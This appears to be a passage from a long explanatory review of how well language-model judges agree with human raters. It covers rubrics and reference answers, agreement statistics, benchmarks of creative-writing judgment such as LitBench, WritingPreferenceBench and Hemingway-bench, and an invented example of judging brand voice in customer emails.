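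TruthfulQA is the most factual of the six, yet it scored about as low as the summaries. Moral choices, on which competent people can disagree, scored nearly as high as sentence meaning. Li and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA answers are hard to judge without a reference answer. Even a question with a factual answer is hard for a judge that doesn't know the answer. Consistent with this, *JudgeProfile* found that judges who chose different winners disagreed more about factual accuracy than about warmth.

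### What a written standard changes

Giving the judge the missing information can greatly improve its accuracy. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested seven models on six datasets of long texts, averaging over 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one dataset, the judge reads a long chain of reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. Average accuracy was 55% without the correct answer and 82% with it. Having the correct answer makes the task easier because the judge only has to compare it with the final answer.

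A written standard can do something similar for expert opinion. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can find the flaws in proposed designs for software such as Linux and Python. Experts argue about these designs, with an average of 94 comments from 15 reviewers per proposal. The benchmark turns the conclusions of each discussion into yes-or-no criteria. For example, one proposal would have let two groups of jobs each hold half of a system's graphics chips while waiting forever for the other half. A criterion can be whether the AI system spotted this flaw.

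Two reviewers independently made 852 of these checks and agreed on 89.6% of them (kappa 0.75). A single verdict from a model judge agreed with a single reviewer's on 89.9% (kappa 0.74). The majority of nine verdicts, three each from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with one reviewer on 92.4% and with the other on 89.7%. When the two reviewers agreed with each other, the majority matched their verdict 95.8% of the time.

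This is the clearest case of a model judge doing as well as a person, but it is limited evidence about judging in general, for two reasons. First, the judges are much newer than those in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, so the better result may be partly due to better models. Second, the experts had already done the hardest part, which was deciding what objections were worth making. If an AI system raises an objection that no expert mentioned, *SLR-Eval* neither rewards nor penalises it, because nobody has established whether the objection is any good. A judge could therefore do very well on this test by recognising experts' points, even if it couldn't tell whether a new point was worth making.

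Rubrics had mixed effects in tests by Chen and colleagues. One dataset contains 200 research reports in Chinese, which experts had scored for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. With a rubric, the judges correctly predicted which of two reports the experts had scored higher 71% of the time on average, up from 55% without one. When the judges compared medical reviews on insight, rubrics lowered their average accuracy from 52% to 48%.

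Rubrics made almost no difference on creative writing. When judges picked the better of two pieces from the WritingPreferenceBench dataset, their average accuracy was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. GPT-5.2 improved by nearly five points, but no other model moved by more than 1.4. The human raters had scored creativity, style and emotional resonance. A likely explanation is that the judges already treat these qualities as important, but can't reliably predict which story readers will find more moving or original, and a list of criteria doesn't help with that.

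### Why the percentages don't line up

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the judges' average accuracy across all settings was 58% on creative writing, 50% on the insight of medical reviews and 45% on a second set of research reports, with tables and figures included. The three percentages come from different procedures, so they do not show that judges understand poems better than reports.

In the writing test, the judge picks one of two texts and the human labels contain no ties, so guessing would get 50%. In the test on research reports, the judge scores each report separately and the researchers compare the scores. They count a tie as an error unless the human scores are also tied. A judge that gave every report a 7 would therefore do far worse than one that guessed at random, though it would be no less informed. They also count it as an error when a judge refuses to answer or the text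 is too long for it. So an accuracy below 50% on reports doesn't mean that a judge is less informed than one that guesses at random.

On writing, GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, scored lowest at 51%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, also fairly small, scored highest at 64%. The newer models scored between 53% and 59% without a rubric. Chen and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that picks by position alone is right once and wrong once, and gets 50% on that pair.

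DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice on 62% of the writing pairs. Its overall accuracy of 58% implies that it agreed with people on about 72% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same. Kimi-K2.6 changed its choice on only 11% of pairs and scored 56% overall, which implies about 57% agreement on the rest, only slightly better than chance. The two models have similar overall scores because DeepSeek's stable choices matched people's more often but were much less common.

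In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked twelve people with software engineering backgrounds to pass or fail 24 AI-written explanations of software bugs. Three models judged the same explanations. On average, a model agreed with a person 86% of the time on whether the explanation identified the problem, 74% on whether it gave a clear causal account and 88% on whether it suggested a usable next step, but only 58% on brevity. The paper concludes that the judges are reliable on the first three criteria and that brevity is more subjective.

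That conclusion doesn't hold up well. People passed 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the explanations on the four criteria. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people at those same rates, at least matching the average model on every criterion. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is below 0.1 on all four criteria when calculated from the reported pass rates, so there is hardly any agreement beyond chance that could fall from one criterion to another.

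Kappa is often low when nearly every item gets the same verdict, so this doesn't prove that the judges lacked skill. The figures imply that at least half of the participants passed every explanation on the first three criteria. Since people as a group considered none of the explanations bad on those criteria, there was no way to see whether a judge would have caught a bad one.

Brevity was the only criterion on which most people failed some of the explanations. The models passed 90% of the explanations for brevity and people passed 58%, so the models were much more tolerant of length. People were also divided, and never unanimous. A judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with an individual 67% of the time, which is the highest rate possible, and the models were about nine points below it. Porbeck and colleagues are probably right that brevity is partly a matter of taste,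 but an editor could make it checkable by setting a word limit.

### Texts of similar quality

Agreement also depends on how different the texts are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 50 open-ended chatbot requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 responses and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs. Most preference datasets have only a few ratings per item, which makes it hard to distinguish a text that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the readers love.

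The researchers compared these ratings with scores from four model judges (including GPT-4o), six reward models and 56 ordinary language models. Each language model's score measured how predictable the text was to that model. All three kinds of score correlated less with people's average rating among responses that people had rated about equally, and also among responses on which people disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues see this as a sign that current models are poor at recognising when several different answers are equally good.

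They may be right, but some of the drop would happen with any judge. A kitchen scale accurate to within 50 grams will rank bags of flour weighing from one to ten kilograms almost perfectly. If ten bags all weigh about one kilogram, the same scale will put many of them in the wrong order, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Selecting responses of similar quality likewise removes the differences that were easiest to detect. This is still a practical problem, because people often want a judge to choose between two good drafts.

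In Li and colleagues' results, MT-Bench had the lowest intraclass correlation of the six benchmarks (0.52) but also the smallest average distance between the models' scores and the students' scores (8.5% of the scale). This can happen because the intraclass correlation compares disagreements with the differences between items, so small disagreements count for more when all the answers receive similar scores. On TruthfulQA, the average distance was 15.7%, the largest of the six, so the models and the students disagreed substantially by either measure.

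Still, noisy human scores don't explain the low correlation on MT-Bench. The average of the twelve students' scores had a reliability of 0.90, so another dozen similar students would probably have produced much the same averages. The students had a common view of which answers were better, and the models captured only part of it.

The choice of scale matters more on these benchmarks as well. When Li and colleagues compared each model's scores across the three scales, the average intraclass correlation was 0.94 for sentence meaning but 0.74 for MT-Bench. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a consistent model could have converted a 4 out of 5 into an 8 out of 10, but on the less well-defined tasks the models often didn't.

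No scale gave the highest agreement with people on every benchmark. Agreement on summaries fell from 0.58 on the 0–5 scale to 0.46 on the 0–10 scale, and on TruthfulQA it fell from 0.57 to 0.40. The 0–10 scale gave the highest agreement on MT-Bench, at 0.57, and the 0–100 scale gave the highest on sentence meaning, at 0.93. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so some of these differences could be due to chance, and anyone setting up a judge should try more than one scale on their own texts.

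### Have judges already reached the human ceiling?

A more optimistic view is that people agree so little about subjective qualities that model judges already perform as well as people. Huang and colleagues argue something close to this for emotional support. They propose to establish trust in a judge without human ratings, partly by showing that different models agree. A panel of five model families agreed on rankings at about 0.84, which the paper describes as "at or above the human inter-rater ceiling".

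However, the 0.84 measures agreement among models, while the ceiling is a limit on how well anyone can predict people. Models can agree with each other much more than they agree with people. In Mukherjee and colleagues' medical dataset, models choosing the better of two answers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.45 and with people at 0.13.

Changing a rubric can also raise agreement among judges without making them better at predicting people's judgments. When Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that judges had to count things, the spread of scores between strong judges fell by 85%. This is useful if the count is what matters, but if people care about something the count leaves out, the judges will agree on the wrong answer.

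Huang and colleagues' judges correlated with people at about 0.40, nearly as high as the correlation between people (0.45), but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.45 is a general figure, while the 0.40 comes from comparing the judges with participants' ratings of 64 conversations they had taken part in, and it rises to 0.62 among those with the highest scores. If two people correlate at 0.45, a perfect judge could reach about 0.67 with one of them, again assuming independent raters. Even on a favourable reading, the judges are near the level of agreement between people and well below that maximum.

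The claim has better support where experts have written down what they are looking for. *SLR-Eval*'s judges matched the human level. With a rubric, Chen and colleagues' judges agreed with experts' average scores on 71% of comparisons between research reports. Agreement among the experts was 68%, but an average is easier to match than one expert's scores. There is no comparable human figure for creative writing, but Chen and colleagues used only pairs on which at least two of three raters had agreed, so human disagreement alone is unlikely to explain the judges' low accuracy.

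The table below collects the main comparisons. Figures in different rows use different measures and should not be compared directly.

| Criterion | Study | Judge–human agreement | Human–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a design review makes a listed point | *SLR-Eval* | 89.9% (kappa 0.74) | 89.6% (kappa 0.75) |
| Task quality | Mukherjee and colleagues | correlation 0.42 | correlation 0.47 |
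| Unsupported content | Mukherjee and colleagues | correlation 0.24 | correlation 0.36 |
| Grammar and naturalness | Mukherjee and colleagues | correlation 0.21 | correlation 0.36 |
| Same meaning in two sentences | Li and colleagues | intraclass correlation 0.91 | 0.98 (reliability of a 12-person average) |
| Truthfulness, with no reference answer | Li and colleagues | intraclass correlation 0.57 | 0.88 (same measure) |
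| Quality of open-ended chat answers | Li and colleagues | intraclass correlation 0.52 | 0.90 (same measure) |
| Identifying the cause of a bug | Porbeck and colleagues | 86% | 91% side with the majority |
| Brevity | Porbeck and colleagues | 58% | 67% side with the majority |
| Quality of research reports, with a rubric | Chen and colleagues | 71% | 68% |
| Better piece of creative writing | Chen and colleagues | 51% to 64% | not reported |
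| Quality of emotional support | Huang and colleagues | correlation about 0.40 | correlation about 0.45 |

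## Can a model judge pick the better story or poem?

The judges that Chen and colleagues tested picked the better piece of creative writing 51% to 64% of the time. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the best general-purpose judge was right 73% of the time and a specially trained reward model 78%. The results differ partly because Chen and colleagues used trained raters' verdicts as the correct answers, while Fein and colleagues used votes from Reddit.

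### What an upvote records

*LitBench*, which Fein and colleagues published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, uses pairs of stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. People there write short stories based on prompts that others post, and readers upvote the ones they like. Both stories in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. The 43,827 training pairs date from before 2023, and the 2,480 test pairs are later.

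Raw vote counts favor stories posted early, which have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and their totals had to differ by at least 25%. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often.

These rules seem to matter a lot. A small reward model trained without the rule about posting times got only 65% of the test pairs right. Another, trained on pairs that weren't balanced for length, got 70% but strongly favored longer stories. The test pairs follow all the rules, though, so a model trained on pairs chosen the same way has an advantage.

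Upvotes still reflect more than the quality of the writing. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that an author's reputation, the time of posting and social dynamics can all affect them. Voters also may not have compared the two stories, since a reader who liked one may never have opened the other. The forum's users have their own tastes, too. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they noticed that winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. One very short winner describes a singer performing to thunderous applause, then reveals that the singer is in the shower.

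To test whether the votes reflected writing quality, the researchers used a program to find 32 features that distinguished the stories in a pair, then fitted a formula that predicted the winner from those features. It was right for 61.2% of new pairs. Introspection and witty dialogue counted in a story's favour, and long passages of world-building counted against it. These look like literary qualities, and the result shows that the writing affects the votes. But because the formula used only the text, it can't measure how much the votes also depend on other things, such as how well known the author is.

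### A reward model learns one forum's taste

Fein and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models that had not been trained on the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at 73%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71% and GPT-4.1 at 70%. The small Llama 3.1 8B got 58%. All are old models now. The researchers wrote six prompts, three of which asked the judge to predict Reddit upvotes, and used whichever worked best for each model family.

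A reward model built on Llama 8B and trained on the votes reached 78% accuracy, beating much larger models that hadn't been trained on them. Nobody knows how close that is to the rate at which two groups of people would agree, because each pair has only one result, from one group of Reddit users. A second group might have reversed many of those results.

The reward model's training doesn't carry over well to other stories and readers. For 40 of the prompts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst. They showed these to 46 paid readers in the US and UK, with 10 to 13 readers per pair. The readers chose the story the reward model had scored higher 56.4% of the time. This is better than chance, and Fein and colleagues present it as validation, but the margin is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories,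 which should be the easiest pair to tell apart.

The reward model scored 67% on one existing set of writing comparisons and between 47% and 54% on four others. These five sets consist largely of AI-written text and edited drafts. The model seems to have learned what r/WritingPrompts users like in stories written by people, and a publisher with different readers would need to train a model on different votes.

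### Pairs without obvious mistakes

A judge can often find the better text by spotting errors in the worse one. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, first released in October 2025, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Chen and colleagues used 263 of these pairs in their own tests.

Two writing instructors outlined the tasks, which range from poems to marketing emails. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Then 11 trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred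 the same answer, their scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths weren't too different.

The matching is looser than it sounds. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. The scoring guide also gives a 1 for awkward wording or a rigid template, so some rejected texts probably had faults that an editor would correct. The average English scores were 2.9 for the preferred texts and 1.6 for the rejected ones, a wide enough gap to make the judges' poor performance more surprising.

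Fourteen general-purpose models, asked to choose on creativity, style and emotional resonance, agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. Ying and colleagues call this indistinguishable from chance, but the judges differed substantially. Someone guessing on 1,200 pairs would nearly always score between 47% and 53%. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% in English and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, so both had clearly picked up something that the annotators valued. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too low to be guessing and means it tended to prefer the texts that the annotators had rejected.

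The next table averages the 14 judges' results by genre. The pair counts are inferred from the published percentages and add up to 1,200 and 600.

| Genre | English pairs | Accuracy in English | Chinese pairs | Accuracy in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents, such as reports and cover letters | 242 | 62% | 107 | 46% |
| Promotional writing | 227 | 60% | 118 | 38% |
| Non-fiction | 128 | 56% | 59 | 61% |
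| Fiction | 321 | 53% | 172 | 66% |
| Humour | 205 | 49% | 109 | 45% |
| Poetry | 25 | 65% | 11 | 56% |
| Scripts | 23 | 32% | 11 | 62% |
| Role-playing | 29 | 50% | 13 | 47% |

Ying and colleagues emphasize the differences between genres, but the largest ones come from very few texts. In their summary, they report that individual models range from 18.2% to 81.8%. Two reward models have exactly those scores on Chinese poetry, where one got 2 of 11 answers right and the other got 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 80% on English poems to 35% on English scripts is based on 25 poems and 23 scripts. With so few pairs, this benchmark can't show whether models are good judges of poetry.

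The results for the larger genres are more reliable. In English, practical writing was generally easier to judge than fiction, but in Chinese the pattern was reversed. All 14 judges picked the annotators' choice less than half the time on Chinese promotional writing, so they must have shared a preference that the annotators didn't. The cause could be the language, the texts or the seven annotators, since all three changed together. The order of the texts may also have affected the results, as the description of the procedure doesn't mention showing each pair in both orders. Among the genres with more than 100 pairs in each language, only humour was below 50% in both.

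### Does it help to write out the reasoning?

The best-known result from WritingPreferenceBench is that reward models that reason in writing before choosing "achieve 81.8% accuracy", against 52.7% for ordinary reward models that only give a score, but the 81.8% comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two reasoning reward models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, while RM-Mistral-7B, which writes no reasoning, scored 62.6%.

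The 52.7% figure is also doubtful, because it averages four ordinary reward models and two of them have almost identical English results. Nvidia's AceMath-7B and the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same score in seven of the eight genres, the same average and the same spread. They differ only on functional documents (48.0% and 49.0%). Their Chinese results are very different, so one of the English rows is probably a copying mistake. That would also weaken the paper's claim that larger reward models do no better than smaller ones.

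The only evidence that reasoning helps comes from one very good model, and something else about that model may explain its success. Among the 14 general-purpose judges, those designed to reason at length did no better than the others.

Fein and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate when they wrote out their reasoning. They trained one set of models to answer only "A" or "B", and another to write a rationale first, imitating rationales by GPT-4.1. Accuracy was 78% without rationales and 72% with them. This is a fairer test than comparing unrelated models, because the rationale was the main difference between the two sets. But it tests only one way of teaching a model to reason. GPT-4.1 picked the winner 70% of the time, so the reward models may have learned reasons from its rationales that the voters didn't share.

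Developers can instead reward a model for reaching the right verdict, whatever reasoning it writes on the way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a judge with only two options will often be right for bad reasons, which training will then reinforce. This is less of a problem in math, where a wrong proof rarely ends in the right number.

Their remedy uses critiques written by people. A helper model learns from these critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second helper checks whether the judge's critique makes each point correctly (m points), leaves it out (u) or gets it wrong (e). The critique's score is

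q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Suppose a good critique of two stories should make five points, one of which is that the first story's ending is rushed. If the judge gets three points right, gets one wrong and leaves one out, its score is 6/9, or 0.67. During training, the judge receives this score as a bonus only if it also picks the right text. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques, yet the method beat the alternatives on all seven benchmarks in the study, including *LitBench*.

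This may explain why the two benchmarks' results differ. Reasoning can help a judge if it leads the judge to what readers noticed, but it can hurt if it supplies plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the readers' choice. Neither benchmark tested this explanation directly.

### Five out of five for every AI story

Both benchmarks so far compare either two stories by people or two by models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses both kinds together, with 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 20 stories from each of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers scored the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who or what had written them. So did a model judge, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored one quality at a time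 so that a story's fluency score wouldn't affect its originality score.

Readers found the two sets nearly equal. For creativity, the human stories averaged 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI stories scored significantly higher only on elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity (the sense of a genuine personal voice).

The judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality, fluency, elaboration, effectiveness and value. The human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so the judge's bias towards AI was only 0.1 points on that quality, though it was 0.7 on novelty. The identical scores are a bigger problem for anyone choosing between AI drafts, because a judge that gives 100 stories the same mark can't be used to pick the best one.

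The human stories received more varied scores, so Tutone and colleagues could check whether the judge and the readers ranked them similarly. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how many pairs of stories the two rank in the same order with how many they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, the judge put about 66% of pairs in the readers' order for elaboration, 62% for creativity and 50% for surprise, which is the same as guessing.

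The judge and the readers also seemed to mean different things by "creative". Readers' creativity scores correlated most strongly with their scores for qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration, and did not correlate with its scores for surprise.

The study may make the judge look worse than it is, because each story had only about 2.2 ratings and the readers' averages are therefore noisy. If two readers' scores correlated at 0.3, for example, even a perfect judge would reach an ordinary correlation of only about 0.7 with those averages. Still, noise could lower the correlation for surprise to 0.01 only if readers barely agreed about which stories were surprising.

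The comparison between human and AI stories has a different weakness. Every story was available in Italian, the native language of over 90% of the volunteers, but Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones. Readers who chose Italian therefore read human plots in a model's prose, which may be one reason they found the two sets so similar.

The judge's bias is better described as a preference for AI writing in general. Tutone and colleagues call it self-preference, but the judge was a Llama model and none of the stories came from one. One theory is that the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot teaches it to write predictably and to reward predictable writing when it judges.

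Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this theory on two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, for which every stage of training is public. The model from each stage wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the writing more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, the trained Zephyr models' stories were about 24% less surprising per word than those of the untrained version. But no trained judge became as much as one percentage point more likely to prefer the more predictable story, though the data can't rule out a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Training also made the judges more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared.

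The same study included a simple test that anyone using a judge could copy. The researchers paired each story with a copy whose words were in random order. Every judge reliably chose the real story when asked which was better, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. These are small models, with 7 billion parameters, and a leading model would presumably pass. But the result shows that a judge can give confident answers about creativity while ignoring whether the text makes sense.

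### An overwritten college story

Many developers cite their scores on public leaderboards for creative writing. One of these, from a project called EQ-Bench, uses a model judge. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times, and the leaderboard combines rubric scores with pairwise comparisons. Surge AI argues in an undated post that this produces bad rankings, and offers its own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, as an alternative. Surge AI sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers, so it benefits if they stop trusting automatic graders.

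For Hemingway-bench, professional writers, including screenwriters, poets and speechwriters, made over 5,000 comparisons between two answers without knowing which models had written them. The tasks ranged from bedtime stories to emails to a landlord. Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's grader agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". That is below the 50% expected from guessing, but "as little as" suggests that it is the lowest of several results. Surge AI doesn't give any others, or the number of comparisons behind this one, which matters because a judge that guessed on 100 pairs could easily score 43%.

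The examples are more informative than the percentage. One user asked for a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* prints the full answers from Gemini 3 Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Instruct.

Kimi's narrator begins by comparing time to a hound circling a tree. Two sentences later something swings shut on a hinge, then her mother appears in a housecoat the colour of old guilt, wringing a dish towel "like it owed her money". The mountains rise like a rumour, and her mother's letters come in envelopes as thin as repentance. Any one of these might be a good line, but together they slow the story down, because the reader has to work out a new comparison in almost every sentence and few of them reveal anything about the narrator. Near the end the story jumps ahead to a law degree, two novels and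 an ex-wife, and it finishes with advice to the young.

Gemini's story begins with a mother who packs monogrammed towels and gives unwanted advice. A roommate arrives with a cat called Houdini, which escapes within ten minutes and turns up three days later at the women's rugby house. The jokes are drier, there are fewer comparisons, and the story stays in the first months of college. Its weaknesses are that it has few scenes and ends on a neat moral about choosing who to become.

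Several experts compared the stories, and all of them preferred Gemini's. Surge AI prints one expert's explanation. That expert counted four metaphors in the first two paragraphs, and objected that Kimi's story wasn't about the transition to college because it ended years later. That objection is a little harsh, since most of the story takes place between August and December of the first year. The expert also conceded that Kimi had captured Brown's voice fairly well, so a fan of Brown's novels could reasonably have chosen Kimi's story.

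EQ-Bench's grader also strongly preferred Kimi's story. It rated that story higher on originality, character, atmosphere, writing quality, coherence, following instructions and avoiding clichés, but rated Gemini's higher on avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload". The grader therefore marked Kimi's story down for overwriting but gave this little weight in the overall verdict. Cao and colleagues found this kind of difference in priorities between model judges. Different priorities don't fully explain why the grader and the expert chose different stories, because they also disagreed about which one was more coherent.

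In another example, a woman asked for a text message telling her partner she was leaving him. One answer had headings and numbered reasons, like a business report, and promised the partner plenty of time with the children, though the woman had said she was leaving them with him. The grader preferred this answer's writing and praised its organisation and transitions. A professional writer preferred a short, plain message by GPT-5.2 Chat. A better judge should have caught the checkable mistake about the children, but the headings were wrong only because people don't write text messages that way.

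Surge AI chose these examples to make its case, and the grader it used was old. Surge AI says EQ-Bench's grader is based on Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, before either of the models that wrote the college stories. Copies of EQ-Bench's website from 2025 list version 3 of the creative writing test and name the same Claude model as the judge for a companion test of emotional intelligence. EQ-Bench's author, Samuel Paech, doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Without a test of a newer judge on the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the problem remains.

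Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best general-purpose judge of *LitBench*'s Reddit stories. A difference between the texts may explain why it did poorly against professional writers. Vivid imagery and varied sentences may be a sign of skill in amateur stories, but nearly all AI stories have them, so a judge that prefers more of them will favour the stories that overdo them.

The two projects also disagree about whose preferences a judge should match. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* compared judges partly by how well their creative writing scores matched Chatbot Arena ratings. Surge AI considers Arena votes a poor standard because visitors often choose within seconds and may reward whatever looks impressive at first glance. A judge could therefore predict Arena votes perfectly and still fail Surge AI's test.

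### Which qualities judges detect

Model judges are fairly good at identifying what kind of story they are reading and whether it follows the prompt. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a model judge's labels with people's on 100 stories, covering adherence to the prompt, completeness, genre, style and tone. The judge agreed with the people's combined label 89.9% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. However, labelling a story's tone is much easier than judging whether that tone is effective.

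Model judges can also detect some ingredients of good writing, such as detail and fresh ideas, though less reliably. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five people score 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. On the half written by people, the average rank correlation between a model's scores and the human scores was 0.40 for originality, 0.35 for elaboration and 0.30 for variety of ideas. It was lower for emotion, at 0.20, and for attractiveness (how appealing and engaging the text was), at 0.07. On the half written by GPT-3.5, the correlation for emotion dropped to 0.09, while those for originality, elaboration and variety of ideas stayed about the same or rose.

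Modarres and colleagues found that simple word statistics, such as how varied the vocabulary was, matched people's scores for the three ingredients about as well as the best model judge did. The judges' modest success on these qualities therefore doesn't require much literary understanding. The statistics don't help predict attractiveness, which is what a publisher would most want to know.

Emotion may not always be so hard to judge. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which people agreed well about the psychological depth of stories (an alpha of 0.72). Models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.51 on average and 0.68 for empathy. A full story shows how its characters treat each other, which gives a judge more evidence than a single Persian sentence does.

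Model judges most often miss how a story affects someone who reads it from beginning to end. A twist surprises only a reader who expected something else, a joke depends on timing, and a tenth metaphor is tiresome because the reader has already read nine. In the studies here, judges did worst on such qualities, including surprise, humour, attractiveness and restraint. Most of these judges were released in 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better, but confirming that would require comparing their verdicts with readers' verdicts on new stories.

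A judge with these weaknesses can still be useful for comparing writing systems. The same survey reports that models' ratings correlate highly with people's when they rank whole systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. Random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of stories, but a consistent bias toward ornate prose raises the scores of every system that writes that way. Kimi K2 Instruct was second on EQ-Bench's leaderboard when Surge AI wrote its post. It is 33rd out of 35 on a later version of Surge AI's own leaderboard, which also includes many newer models.

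## Can a model judge tone and brand voice?

A company wants its emails to be clear, to treat customers decently and to sound like the same company every time. Tone is the attitude a text conveys to its reader, such as warmth, impatience or respect. Brand voice is the style an organisation wants to keep across all its texts. A bank might use a serious tone to warn a customer about fraud and a cheerful one to announce a new app, but want the same plain, unhurried voice in both.

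A company's guide to its brand voice typically mixes rules that anyone could apply, such as "no exclamation marks", with descriptions that mean little to someone who doesn't know the brand, such as "confident but never cocky". A model judge may be very good at checking the rules and still be poor at judging whether a text fits the descriptions.

### Two emails about a late apple tree

Suppose that Fernhill, an invented company that sells fruit trees by post, has a short guide for emails about late deliveries.

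| Demand in the guide | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Stay under 80 words | Code |
| No exclamation marks, and never "any inconvenience" | Code |
| Give the new delivery date in the first sentence | Code, using the order record |
| Accept the blame for the delay | A model |
| Say what the customer can do if the new date doesn't suit them | A model |
| Sound like people who grow trees | Fernhill's own staff |
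| Be warm but not chummy | Fernhill's own staff or its customers |

Checking whether an email accepts blame requires a model because the email can blame the courier without using the word "blame", for instance by mentioning that the van came early. A capable model should detect this, and anyone who doubts the result can reread the sentence.

Here is one draft:

> Dear Ms Okafor,
> Your apple tree will now arrive on Thursday 14 May, two days late. We're sorry. We packed it too late for Monday's van, and that was our mistake. We've watered it well and it will be healthy when it reaches you. If Thursday doesn't suit you, reply to this email and we'll arrange another day or refund you in full.
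> Maya, Fernhill

And here is another:

> Dear Ms Okafor,
> Your apple tree won't reach you until Thursday 14 May, two days late, and we're sorry. You may have dug the hole already, and it's our fault that it's still empty, because we missed Monday's van. The tree is well watered and keen to get its roots into some proper soil. If Thursday's no good, just reply and we'll find a better day or give you your money back.
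> Maya, Fernhill

Both emails pass all five rules that code or a model can check. Fernhill's editors could still disagree about them without misreading the emails or the guide. One editor might prefer the second because the writer has pictured the customer's garden, while another might find the joke about the hole chummy, coming from the company that left it empty.

A model judge would probably rate the second email warmer, and most people would agree. But the guide specifies a certain amount of warmth, so the warmer email isn't necessarily better. The guide also doesn't explain how to choose when its requirements conflict, for example if the first email sounds more like a grower and the second is friendlier.

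Cao and colleagues found the same limit when they gave judges rubrics. For each of four judges, they wrote a rubric listing the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels. They then compared the judge's accuracy with that of a formula that used the same attributes but learned from the labels how much weight to give each one. The formula was more accurate than three of the judges and about as accurate as the fourth. Even with a rubric that lists the qualities that matter, a judge still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

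Fernhill could add a rule against jokes in apologies. That would settle this pair, but it would also ban jokes the editors would have liked in other emails. Somebody would first have to decide that jokes were the problem, which takes the same kind of judgement the rule is meant to replace.

### The guide, the editors and the customers

Calling an email "on brand" can mean that it follows the guide, that Fernhill's editors would approve it, or that customers respond well to it. But the editors may reject an email that follows every rule, and customers may respond well to one that the editors would not have sent.

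Each meaning requires different evidence. Fernhill needs emails that someone has carefully checked against the guide to test whether a judge can apply it. It needs a record of what the editors approved and rejected to test whether the judge can predict their decisions, and customers' replies, complaints, cancellations or repeat orders to test whether the judge can predict their reactions. A high score on one of these tests is weak evidence of how the judge would do on the others, and most published studies cover only one.

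### Recognising a tone

Models are good at recognising a tone when the words make it plain. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of models playing games of deception, used a model to label how politely players spoke. The model chose the same label as two researchers had agreed on for 91% of 43 messages (kappa 0.88).

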